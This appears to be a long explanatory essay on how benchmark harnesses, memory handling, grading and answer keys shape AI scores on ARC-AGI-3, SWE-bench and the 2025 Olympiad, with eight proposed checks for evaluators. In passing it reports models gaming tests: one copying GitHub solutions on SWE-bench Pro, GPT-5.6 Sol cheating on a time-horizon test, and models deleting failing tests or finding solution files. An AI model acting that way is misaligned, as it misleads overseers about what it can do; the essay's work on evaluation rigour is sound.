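GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in July did not mark its limit either. Several teams have run it at maximum effort on the same 25 public games in more elaborate harnesses:

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Official | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 62.3% |
| Schema | 96.7% |
| Codex with a tested model of the game | about 99% |

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) has the model write a program that predicts the next grid. The harness checks the program against every past move, uses it to search for a plan, and follows the plan until a prediction fails. On ten of the hardest games, the full harness scored 72.9% with the older Opus 4.8. Replacing the program with a prose description lowered the score to 58.8%, and removing the check on each move during play lowered it to 52.4%.

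In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) found that a stronger model needs less of this support. He compared four versions of a Codex harness, and switching to a better model or a higher effort setting often raised the score more than switching versions did. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol finished every public level even when it only had to keep a written description of the game, though it still had access to code. It used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. In Zeng and colleagues' plain Codex runs, the same model had won 15 of 25 games. Rodionov's prompts asked for an explicit account of the game, and the harness called the model again when it stopped early. Either could explain the difference.

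These results show that the model could solve the games with the right support, but they are a poor basis for comparing it with people. The model could try out a plan inside a program without using any actions, while the human testers had neither a program nor a notepad. ARC Prize makes the same point about its own test of Astra with code and treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

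They also come from public games, which came out before GPT-5.6 Sol. The Foundation's 2026 competition is a better test of whether purpose-built systems can handle unseen games, because it uses the fully private set. Entries run offline on a single graphics processor, with nine hours for all the games. Faisal reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. That score is hard to reconcile with the April claim that engineered harnesses don't carry over to new games, at least if the claim is meant as a general rule.

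### Practice on the format

Keeping the games secret stops a company from training on the answers, but not from training on thousands of similar games. The Foundation believes something like this happened to its earlier benchmarks. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, a set of static grid puzzles, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's number code for colours, though the prompt had not mentioned it.

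The suspicion fell on Opus 5 because Anthropic developed it after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes tests by Guanghan Ning on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzles. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on that kind of game, though they can't show what Anthropic used to train the model.

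Greg Kamradt, the Foundation's president, replied that one bad result on an unusual puzzle could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite a much lower total. The scoring rule is another reason for caution, because it gives late levels the most weight and slow play little credit. A modest gain in ability can turn early failures into complete wins and raise the score sharply, while the same gain would look small on a benchmark with less steep scoring. The difference in size between the two improvements is therefore weak evidence of targeted training.

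There is some evidence that GPT-6 Astra's ability extends beyond ARC-AGI-3. Zeng and colleagues ran it on the 21 public games of *DiG-bench*, which use short strings of text instead of coloured grids. Without any special harness, it won 11 games at medium effort, 16 at high and 19 at maximum. *DiG-bench* appeared in August, only weeks before Astra, which left little time to train for it. Training on hidden-rule games in general could still have helped Astra on both benchmarks.

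Training of this kind can't explain the gap between Astra's scores in the two harnesses, because the model was the same in both, but it does affect what the high scores mean. A model that has practised on many invented games may have learned how to learn such games. That is a real skill, but it may not extend to an unfamiliar office program or a laboratory.

### Can the models see the board?

People see the grid as a coloured picture, but the model gets it as text in the official tests and in OpenAI's tests, which copied them. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) argues that this format is the main obstacle, rather than planning. In October, Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in several forms. With the raw grid of numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions and failed. With an image, it needed 12 to 24 actions. With a description of the scene added, it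 needed 12, and when it could also write code, it needed six. The human baseline is about ten.

Each figure comes from one trial on one easy level. Banwait acknowledges this and presents the test as a diagnosis, but a single trial can't show that perception "governs" the benchmark. In a second test, on a harder level, the model failed from screenshots alone but finished in six actions with a written briefing. But the briefing explained what each object did and how the rules worked, and discovering that is most of the player's task in these games.

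The effect appears smaller in Banwait's own agent, which includes software that turns each grid into a summary of objects and their positions. On the public games, the agent scored 59.4% in one pass without the summary and 63.5% with it. This four-point gain is consistent with perception being one of several difficulties.

The Foundation based its April denial on Opus 4.6's success with the Duke harness, which, as noted, used code for some of the perception. Its May analysis supports the denial better, because the replays show models correctly reporting what moved and then failing to use that information. OpenAI's rerun adds a cleaner comparison: GPT-5.6 Sol still received the grids as text, and its score nearly tripled when only the handling of its memory changed. Images might still have helped the models of early 2026 on some games. Running a range of models on the semi-private games with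 text and with images, keeping everything else the same, would measure how much images help.

### A common interface or normal working conditions

ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness treats every company's model alike and supplies everything needed to solve the games, provided that the model decides for itself what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve them under those conditions, and Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% suggests that current models are not far off. Scores in the Standard harness also still differ widely among the best models. The three latest models in the table of semi-private scores range from 49.8% to 81.2% in it, but only from 97.5% to 100% with the memory features.

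OpenAI argues that nobody uses its models with their private reasoning removed from the conversation. It trains them with that reasoning kept, and its products keep it too. A test that removes the reasoning puts the model in a situation it was not trained for, but the score is then presented as a measure of how well the model learns. The score with the reasoning kept is more useful to someone choosing a model for real work.

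That condition also has drawbacks. The retained reasoning is opaque, so the Foundation can't see what a model carries from one move to the next. Companies' features differ, and a company could in principle tune its compaction to suit this kind of game. Chollet's rule against settings developed for the benchmark depends on being able to detect such tuning.

The choice also changes which model ranks first, from Fable 5.2 in the Standard harness to GPT-6.2 Astra with the memory features. The gain from these features ranges from about 16 points for Fable 5.2 to 48 for Gemini 4 Argon, so no fixed correction would convert one kind of score into the other.

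The Foundation now publishes and labels both scores, so readers can choose the one that answers their question. Results are still hard to interpret for models with only one score, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (5.81%) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (2.82%) in the official results. If those are Standard scores, they are weak evidence of whether the models can learn an unfamiliar game, since GPT-6 Astra at low effort went from 17.5% to 98.0% when it could remember what it had done.

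## One model under several harnesses: coding and mathematics

Changing the harness raised one model's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games by nearly 50 points. Those games depend heavily on memory, so they may not be typical. Coding benchmarks are a better guide to how much harnesses matter in general, because many teams have run the same models on the same tasks with different harnesses.

Most of this evidence comes from SWE-bench and its successors. Each task gives the model a real software project and a description of a bug or missing feature. The model reads files, runs commands and edits the code, and then the grader runs tests that the model hasn't seen.

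### Large gaps for the same model

On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in a standardised harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Zhang and colleagues, who collected these figures, note that the top six models in SEAL were within 4.9 points of each other. The 9.5-point difference between harnesses for Opus 4.5 was about twice the gap between first and sixth place.

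They also cite larger score differences from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs the same models in several harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent, a harness for software work, and 34% with the project's generalist harness. GPT-5 at medium effort fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini fell by nearly 48 points. This version of the benchmark has only 50 tasks, but a 34-point difference is 17 tasks, too many to attribute to chance.

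*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 134 entries on the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks. Among models that appeared with at least two harnesses, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 15.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine harnesses and solved between 168 and 317 tasks, a range of 29.8 points. By comparison, the scores of the top thirty entries span 8.8 points.

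The leaderboard figures probably overstate the effect of changing only the harness. Each team chose its own harness and model, and a team with more time or skill may have tuned both. The range of a model's scores also tends to grow with the number of harnesses, so a model tested with nine will usually show a wider range than a model tested with two. Scores also varied when a team submitted the same harness and model more than once, by a median of 5.4 points across the five such cases. One of those pairs solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks in different submissions, presumably because its makers kept changing the harness without renaming it.

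Liu and colleagues warn that their data can't establish cause. They also held the harness fixed and varied the model, and found a median range of 12.0 points. The choice of harness and the choice of model therefore seem to matter about equally on this leaderboard.

### A controlled test that found little

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, assigned the harnesses themselves. They ran three models with downloadable weights on the same 642 tasks in each of three general-purpose harnesses. The first, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and have no such time limit. The scores were, in per cent:

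| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The harness explained 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the task 31.7%. Nearly all the rest was variation between attempts that none of these factors explained. For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of the six comparisons between harnesses was statistically significant, with a gap of 1.7 points. Inkling was the exception, as its scores under the Pi and OpenCode harnesses differed by 7.5 points, or about 48 tasks.

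Token use varied much more than accuracy. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent, twice the 1.3 million it used in Pi, while GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in every harness.

### Why the studies disagree

Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with three models and three harnesses, and it came out the other way. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and ran each combination twice. The minimal harness had no retries, no compression of long histories and no checks. The improved one added compression and retries, and the full one added self-checks, detection of repeated actions and a way to return to an earlier state. The average scores were, in per cent:

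| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

They calculated the variance of each model's score across harnesses, and the variance of the scores in each harness across models. On average, the first was 7.8 times the second. The same ratio for the scores from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* is about 0.22, so there the variance across models was more than four times the variance across harnesses.

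Much of the contrast comes from the choice of models. Zhang and colleagues picked three models because they were close on a public ranking, which makes the second variance small and the ratio large. Dan and colleagues included Inkling, which was well behind the other two. Without Inkling, the ratio in their data rises from 0.22 to about 0.8, and both variances are tiny.

The harnesses differed too. Zhang and colleagues deliberately built one without features that most working harnesses have. Dan and colleagues compared three finished products, whose developers had presumably already fixed the worst faults. Dan and colleagues' tasks also left little room for improvement, because a model that solves 96% of them can gain at most four percentage points from a better harness.

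Percentages of variance can also make an effect look smaller than it is. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, the average score rose by ten points from the minimal harness to the full one. But whether a single attempt succeeds depends mostly on the task and on luck. An outcome with a 58% chance of success has a variance of 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.244, and the variance of the three harness averages is 0.7% of that. So a ten-point gain, which most developers would welcome, amounts to 0.7% of the variance, compared with the 0.3% that Dan and colleagues found on the same scale. The two harness effects are therefore closer in size than they appear from the figures 7.8 and 0.22.

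Noise affects the smaller differences. Zhang and colleagues count six cases, out of a possible nine, in which two models swap places when the harness changes. Three of the six depend on a gap of half a point, which is one attempt in 200. Dan and colleagues counted one attempt per task but used many more tasks, and put the standard error of each score at 0.6 to 1.4 points.

Some of the older gaps may reflect faults in the benchmark. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 original tasks. They also cut off internet access after finding that one model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. Once they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. A harness with web tools, such as Claude Code, could have raised a score by giving the model access to the answers. This may explain part of Claude Opus 4.5's 9.5-point gain, though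 the two scores aren't enough to tell how much.

### Do harnesses agree on which model is best?

Harnesses that give different scores might still rank models in the same order. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how far harnesses agree on nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Its measure is 1 if two harnesses always agree on how the models compare and 0 if one harness's comparison is no help in predicting the other's. It ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, which tests using websites, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests reproducing published research.

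Each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, so these estimates are rough. The 95% interval runs from almost 0 to 0.58 for the lower figure and from 0.63 to 0.95 for the higher one. The intervals don't overlap, which is decent evidence that agreement differs between benchmarks. Agreement can also be low because the models tested were close in ability, since changing the harness can easily hide or reverse small differences.

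More tasks don't solve the problem. Let *M* be the variance in ability that persists whichever harness a model runs in, and *H* the variance that comes from particular models suiting particular harnesses. With unlimited tasks and *k* harnesses, the reliability of a model ranking approaches

*M* / (*M* + *H*/*k*)

If *M* and *H* are equal, reliability with a single harness can't exceed 0.5, however many tasks it runs. The limit rises to 0.67 with two harnesses and 0.89 with eight. On Online-Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues estimate that infinitely many tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

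Rankings of complete systems, each a particular model in a particular harness, were much more reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99. A leaderboard can therefore help a buyer choose a coding agent even when it is a poor guide to which underlying model is most capable.

In the coding data, which harness works better can depend on the model. GLM-5.3 got its best score in the Pi harness, where Inkling got its worst. On the SWE-bench leaderboard, Liu and colleagues found that the advantage of one harness over another depended significantly on the model in six of nine comparisons. In two of them, the better harness for one model was the worse one for another.

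### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

In mathematics, a harness can make a large difference to a model's score without adding any tools. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students write full proofs for six problems worth seven points each. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competitions before the problems can enter training data, reported that models scored below 40% on the 2025 Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 31.6%, or about 13 of the 42 points, too few for a bronze medal.

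Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, then solved five of the six problems with the same model. In their harness, the model writes a solution, then reviews and improves it in a second call. Another call, prompted to act as an Olympiad grader, lists errors and gaps in the proof without fixing them. Because the grader sometimes flags steps that any mathematician would accept, a separate call checks its list. The model then revises the proof, and the checking starts again. The harness accepts a proof only if it passes the grader five times, and gives up if serious errors persist.

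The model could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per call, and in its first attempt it almost always used them all. Huang and Yang consider this too few for a typical Olympiad problem. In their loop, even a draft that needed no corrections would take at least seven calls, allowing about 229,000 thinking tokens in total. Harder problems took more calls, and for Problem 3 they began with 20 drafts.

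MathArena's test selected the best of 32 answers, which together had room for about a million thinking tokens at the same limit. The comparison doesn't hold total computation equal, so it can't show exactly how much of the gain came from the loop's design. But it suggests that how a model uses its tokens matters, as well as how many it uses. A loop can continue working on an unfinished proof, while 32 separate attempts may all reach the limit before completing one.

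In the first version of the result, Huang and Yang told the model to try induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. Both are standard methods, but choosing a method is part of solving an Olympiad problem. They later removed the two hints, changed nothing else, and still obtained both proofs with more computation, so none of the five solutions now depends on hints.

They report a final score of about 85.7%, or 36 points, which is one more than five complete proofs would earn, presumably for partial work on Problem 6. Their main evidence is the proofs, which they print in full. The same loop also solved five problems with Grok 4 and five with GPT-5, which had scored 21.4% and 38.1% in MathArena's test.

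Better evidence comes from a contest that Huang and Yang didn't mark. MathArena ran their published code on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code came out, so Huang and Yang could not have tuned it for those problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% in the loop, which would have ranked 92nd and third among the 434 human contestants. The loop removed 87% of the model's shortfall from a full score.

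### Why a simple loop can add so much

Huang and Yang conclude that the ability was latent in the model and that the loop drew it out. Epoch AI's *We Didn't Learn Much from the IMO* interprets Google's Deep Think system similarly, as realising potential already visible in ordinary models. MathArena's own results showed some sign of this potential, since Gemini 2.5 Pro fully solved one of the Olympiad problems in at least one of its four attempts.

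*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the whole ability is always in the model. Suppose a model can only answer whether a one-way street runs directly from one junction on a map to another. Finding out whether any route leads from the station to the harbour takes a search, which a harness can carry out using the model's answers. The harness keeps a list of the junctions it has reached. For each one, it asks the model whether a street runs from there to each other junction, and it adds any new junctions to the list. With 100 junctions, it needs at most 10,000 questions.

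They prove that a model of fixed depth can't solve every such map by itself if the number of tokens in its working grows no faster than the logarithm of the map's size. Workings that short are so few that a shallow circuit could check them all at once, so they add no real power. The proof assumes that shallow circuits of this kind can't solve every route-finding problem, which most experts believe but nobody had proved when the paper appeared. Under those conditions, a model can get every step of a search right and still be unable to carry out the search.

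The theorem doesn't cover models that write out many steps of their working. In one of their experiments, small models learned to simplify expressions with 20 arithmetic operations. Models that had learned to write out only a few steps did far better in a harness, but the harness no longer helped once they had learned to write out 19 of the 20. Unlike Huang and Yang's harness, this one could check each proposed step against the correct one.

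They also tested the idea on competition mathematics, without an outside check. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 64 solutions and merged them in groups of four until one remained, for 85 calls in all. This raised its accuracy from about 31% to 43.6%. They then trained the same model on records of the whole process to see if it could reproduce the result in one answer. Its accuracy levelled off at about 36%. A model with 4 billion parameters, given the same training, closed the gap.

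This fits the theory but doesn't establish it, because a model that fails to learn something from examples might have learned it another way. Gai and colleagues had also switched off the model's reasoning mode, although under their theory long working should help. They found less to gain with QED-Nano, a model trained specifically to write Olympiad proofs. Combinations of up to seven calls produced no clear improvement.

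What a harness adds depends on what the model can already do in one answer. At the same 2025 Olympiad, Google DeepMind (2025) reached the gold-medal standard with an advanced version of Gemini that wrote its proofs directly from the official problems within the time limit. This system did internally what another model could do only with a loop around it.

### More work, new facts or a ready-made method

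*Interaction Scaling* (Li and Shi, 2026) distinguishes loops by where their information comes from. A harness that runs the model's code and reports what happened adds information from outside the model and the prompt, while having the model reread its own work or pick one of many answers does not. On 15 hard coding tasks with the same token budget, Claude Sonnet 4 solved an average of 86.7% when a perfect judge chose the best of its attempts, and 100% when it could see test results and revise.

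The gap is only two tasks, and the model received unusually helpful feedback. The tests that guided its revisions also decided its score, and when its code failed, it received the failing input and the expected output. The perfect judge used the same tests only to choose between finished attempts, so there the model never saw the expected output. SWE-bench hides its tests from the model for good reason, although a programmer may well have such tests to work with.

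Li and Shi argue that loops without outside information reach a ceiling. Huang and Yang's loop also used no outside information, yet it raised Gemini's score from 13 points to gold-medal level. The two results are compatible because an Olympiad problem already contains everything needed to prove the answer, and the model just hadn't done enough work on it. A coding task may depend on how a particular library behaves, and a model that doesn't know this can't work it out by thinking longer.

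A harness can also do the task itself. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited ComtradeBench, a test of collecting trade records from an unreliable source. Two leading models both scored 97.5, while a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The harness retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result, so it made the decisions that the benchmark was supposed to test.

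The grader was also flawed. It checked only the form of the records, so invented records scored the same as correct ones. When Zhang, Motaali and colleagues handed the decisions back to the models and checked whether the records were correct, scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open models. Changing only the harness or only the grader would not have been enough. The zeros may not reflect bad decisions, because the models now also had to write out all the records, and a weak model could fail at that even if its decisions were sound.

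They propose a simple condition: a score can count as evidence of a model's ability only if the harness leaves to the model every decision that the benchmark claims to test. Applied to the loops described so far, the condition gives different answers:

| What the harness supplies | Example | What success shows about the model |
|---|---|---|
| More steps, memory and checks by the same model | Huang and Yang's Olympiad loop | It can find the steps and recognise many of its own errors |
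| Facts from outside | Li and Shi's test results | It can correct its work when shown what went wrong |
| The method | The million-move Tower of Hanoi run | It can apply a given rule reliably, with voting |
| The decisions being tested | ComtradeBench's original harness | Almost nothing |

The boundaries are not sharp. Huang and Yang's prompts contain no mathematics specific to the problems, but they do describe what an Olympiad grader will accept. Retries can also hide the checker's contribution. A program that typed at random would eventually write any proof, and a perfect checker would pick it out, but the mathematical ability would belong to the checker. This objection has little force in the Olympiad loop, where the same model writes and checks the proofs and succeeds after tens of drafts rather than billions.

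The complete proofs depended on both the model and the loop, because Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably produce them alone. But every mathematical idea in them came from the model, and the loop added only a sequence of steps that would suit any proof. It is fair to say that the model could solve these problems with more room and a routine for checking its work. MathArena's low score remains good evidence that it usually couldn't solve them in a single answer.

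The loop failed on Problem 6 with all three models. Gemini's proof assumed that each tile in a grid must lie entirely to one side of the uncovered squares, but a single tile can extend across both sides. Even with more room and repeated checking, Gemini did not produce a correct proof. This failure is better evidence of a gap in its mathematics than any of its failures in MathArena's test on problems it then solved in the loop.

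## What to show before calling a failure a limit

Each of these disputes began with a reported failure. Someone then suspected one part of the test, and a control changed that part to see how much of the failure would go away:

| Failure reported | Part suspected | Control | What it recovered | What still failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi: collapse at about eight disks | Length of the answer | One move per call, with voting | 20 disks without a mistake | One long answer, even with the method in the prompt |
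| River Crossing: zero with six or more pairs | Impossible puzzles | Remove them | Those zeros no longer count | Three pairs, sometimes by the fourth crossing |
| Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet: GPT-4 well below people | Counting along the alphabet | Let it run code | Scores close to people's | Digit matrices with the gap moved |
| School problems with new numbers: 22 of 25 models did worse | Chance, larger numbers | Reanalysis of 20 models | All but four significant declines | Four models |
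| School problems with irrelevant clauses: GPT-4o fell to 63.1% | Ambiguous clauses | New questions, filtered for ambiguity | All but 0 to 2 points of the drop | Perhaps a few points |
| Qwen3-8B: 51.55% on school problems | 256-token limit | 1,024 tokens | A score of 93.18% | About 7% of the problems |
| GPT-3 arithmetic: ability seemed to appear suddenly | Exact matching | Partial credit | Smooth progress | Thresholds on two exam collections |
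| GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3-hour time horizon | Cheating counted as failure | Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Unknown without new, honest attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3 | Lost memory | Retained reasoning and compaction | 25 points | 61.7 points, mostly recovered later with code |
| Claude Opus 4.5: 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro | Harness | Claude Code | 9.5 points | 44.6% of the tasks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: 31.6% on the 2025 Olympiad | Single answers | Loop of drafting and checking | Five of six problems | Problem 6 |

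Every control changed the result, but some failures remained under nearly every one. The suspected causes vary so much that no single check would have found them all.

### Eight checks, in order

The order of the checks matters because a fault missed early can make later checks misleading. A River Crossing puzzle with six pairs and a boat that holds three has no solution, so models fail it at any token budget and in any harness, and people fail it too. An evaluator who made all those comparisons before checking that the puzzle could be solved would take each failure as further evidence of a limit.

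1. Make sure that every item has a solution and that the answer key is right. A search program can do this for puzzles. For other items, someone who hasn't seen the key can solve a sample. Wrong keys distort more than accuracy. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft US guidance, describes what happened when researchers dropped the tasks with known grading errors from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Almost every agent then seemed better at predicting its own failures, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

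2. Read the stop reasons, then a sample of the failed attempts. This comes before any change to the test because it shows which changes are worth trying. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends looking for misread instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals. A model that declines to answer hasn't shown that it can't. NAAIMES also advises comparing early results with the developer's published scores, in case the provider is serving a degraded copy of the model, for example one with the wrong chat format.

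3. Ask for the answer in a second form, and add a finer grade to the original one. If the failure disappears when the model can answer in free text, the format probably caused it. A finer grade separates near misses from answers with nothing right in them, and saved outputs are often enough for the regrading. If the grader is a language model, someone should check it against human judgments on a representative sample.

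4. Test any suspected auxiliary demand separately. The two possible results aren't equally informative. If a model can't find the next letter in a shuffled alphabet, its failure on analogies in that alphabet is almost no evidence about analogies. If it can, the suspicion weakens but doesn't go away, because the model may still lose its place when it also has to work out the rule.

5. Run several harnesses, including the one the model normally runs in, and compare them task by task. Hardy and colleagues found that changing the harness can change which tasks a model solves even when its total score doesn't improve. Tasks that a model fails in every harness are the best candidates for a limit. The search for a better harness or prompt needs its own items. Suppose a model has a 50% chance on each of 100 items, and an evaluator tries ten prompts that make no difference. The best of the ten will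 score about 58% on average, purely by luck.

6. Repeat the runs and give intervals. After one failed attempt at an item, the 95% upper bound on the model's true success rate is still 95%. After five failures it is 45%, and after 25 it is 11%. Repeats also show what kind of failure it is. Suppose two agents both average 70% on 100 tasks. One always fails the same 30, while the other has a 30% chance of failing each task. After five runs, the first agent has 30 tasks it has never solved and the second most likely has none, since 0.3⁵ is about 0.2%. Only the first agent's record points to a limit, and a single run can't tell the two apart.

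7. Give people the same test under the same conditions. Their failures can expose an ambiguous question or an unreasonable time limit. The conditions need care, because they can decide who wins. In an older METR study of AI research tasks, with agents based on models such as o1-preview, all the agents beat human experts when both had two hours. With eight hours, the people did better than the best agent.

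8. Confirm the failure on unseen items and newer models. Unseen items show whether the evaluator has found a general weakness or a quirk of one test. Breadth helps here. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Newer models show whether the claim applies to language models in general or only to last year's.

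The first three checks can show that a model really failed the test. Repeated runs on a representative set of items can show that it is unreliable. To claim that the model can't do the task, you need all the checks, and even then the claim covers only the conditions tested.

Few evaluators can afford all eight. ARC Prize's testing policy caps spending at $10,000 per run and uses one run per score. Delay can also make a study impossible to repeat. Sarkar audited seven claims and assumptions from an earlier study of eight models, but nobody could rerun that study as specified because the provider had retired four of the models within ten weeks. Only the claim that one model came last remained strongly supported. That model stayed last in 99% of resamples of the prompts, while the first-place model stayed first in only 68%.

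### What published guidance asks for

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sets out voluntary practices for choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The recommendations include documenting settings, looking for bugs, quantifying uncertainty and qualifying claims. NIST also encourages evaluators to release transcripts, which would let outsiders do the second check themselves.

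Researchers at Princeton University support most of this but object that the draft treats the number of attempts per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They also want evaluators to vary the wording of tasks and record how confident an agent is in its own work.

NIST has since covered the statistics in a separate publication, AI 800-3. It recommends generalised linear mixed models, a kind of regression that can allow for some questions being harder than others. Using results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks, it shows that this method often measures uncertainty more precisely than the usual ones.

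NAAIMES builds on the NIST draft and says much more about elicitation. It tells evaluators to keep three separate sets of items: a handful to explore with, 70 to 80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20 to 30% for the final score. It calls tuning on the items used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The suggested split is hard to apply to a small benchmark. With 100 items, at most 30 remain for the final score, and 15 correct out of 30 gives a 95% interval from 33% to 67%. However, NAAIMES adds that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of items matters more.

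The NAAIMES guidance leaves out the interpretation of results and most of what is specific to testing agents. An evaluator who followed all of it would have a score from a well-run test but no rule for deciding when a low score shows a limit. The guidance suggests human baselines where they suit the purpose, but it does not require people to work under the same conditions as the model.

For agents, NAAIMES points to other documents, including the Agentic Benchmark Checklist that Zhu and colleagues published in 2025. The checklist has two central requirements. An agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and a passing grade should mean that the agent completed the task. τ-bench failed the second requirement by counting some empty responses as successes. The two requirements cover solvable items, sound grading and auxiliary demands well, but they apply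 only to the benchmark's design. Someone could still run a model with too small a token budget on a benchmark that meets both.

Bean and colleagues, whose review supplied many of the figures on benchmark design at the start, also write mainly for benchmark makers. They recommend defining the ability, keeping unrelated demands out of the test, choosing representative items, guarding against leaked answers, using statistical tests and analysing errors. NAAIMES's advice on defining an ability closely follows theirs. Bean and colleagues say less about the harness, which matters more for agents than for single questions.

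Zhang and colleagues propose that every agent score come with a Harness Card, a form with seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. Under "context", for example, the evaluator would state how much history the model can see and what happens to the rest. Readers of the first ARC-AGI-3 scores would have learned from such a card that the models were losing their private reasoning. For comparisons between models, Zhang and colleagues call for either one fixed harness or a grid of at least two models and two harnesses.

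The card leaves out answer keys and human testers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure alone may not stop someone from choosing a harness that favours one model, but the card would at least let others see the choice and test a different harness.

### Can a defender always blame the test?

One objection to these checks is that no test is perfect, so if critics have to rule out every possible fault, no failure will ever count against a model.

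But a failure can be good evidence before anyone has ruled out every fault. Let *q* be the probability, before the test, that the model lacks the ability. Let *f* be the probability that a model with the ability would fail anyway, because of the test. If a model without the ability always fails, then after a failure the probability that the model lacks it is

*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*f*)

If *q* is 50% and the puzzle is impossible, *f* is 1, so the probability stays at 50% and the failure is no evidence of a limit. With the same *q*, the probability rises to 71% if *f* is 0.4, and to 91% if good controls lower *f* to 0.1. Nobody can measure *f* exactly, but when a defender suggests another fault, the critic should become less confident only to the extent that the fault is likely and could have caused the failure.

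Evaluators can also name possible excuses for failure before they see the results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents attempted whole research projects. Before the runs, according to R&D World, two-thirds of the coauthors surveyed said that limits of the harness might explain a failure. The agents did fail, so the team reran one experiment in Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Nearly every kind of failure recurred. The rerun covers only one experiment and one other harness, but it fairly tests an excuse the researchers had named in advance. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) notes that the coauthors also recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes it harder to reinterpret the result later.

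A commitment made in advance is useful only if it is precise. Zhang and colleagues say their claim about harnesses would be refuted by a controlled test on long tasks, with comparable models, in which scores vary more between models than between harnesses. The *SWE-Bench Pro V2* results seem to meet that condition, even without the weakest of the three models. But they claim only that variance across harnesses is "often comparable to or larger than" variance across models, and without the weakest model the ratio of harness to model variation is about 0.8, which is arguably comparable. Zhang and colleagues also concede that they have no firm definition of comparable models. Naming the models and a ratio in advance would have settled what counts as a refutation.

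The second safeguard is to bar help that contains the solution. Researchers can check for this by giving the same help to a system that plainly lacks the ability, like the script that nearly matched the leading models on ComtradeBench. If that system then succeeds, the help probably contains the solution. Whether help gives away the solution also depends on the claim being tested. Giving a model the Tower of Hanoi method can't show that the model would discover the method, but it is fair if the claim is that the model can't follow the method.

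An evaluator who demands five controls before accepting a failure should also check whether a success came from a leaked answer, a loophole or a lucky run. NAAIMES lists ways models have scored without doing the task, such as searching for benchmark answers online, removing tests their code fails, and finding solution files left in the test environment. This standard also discourages endless attempts to turn a failure into a success, because the evaluator must then check each new success.

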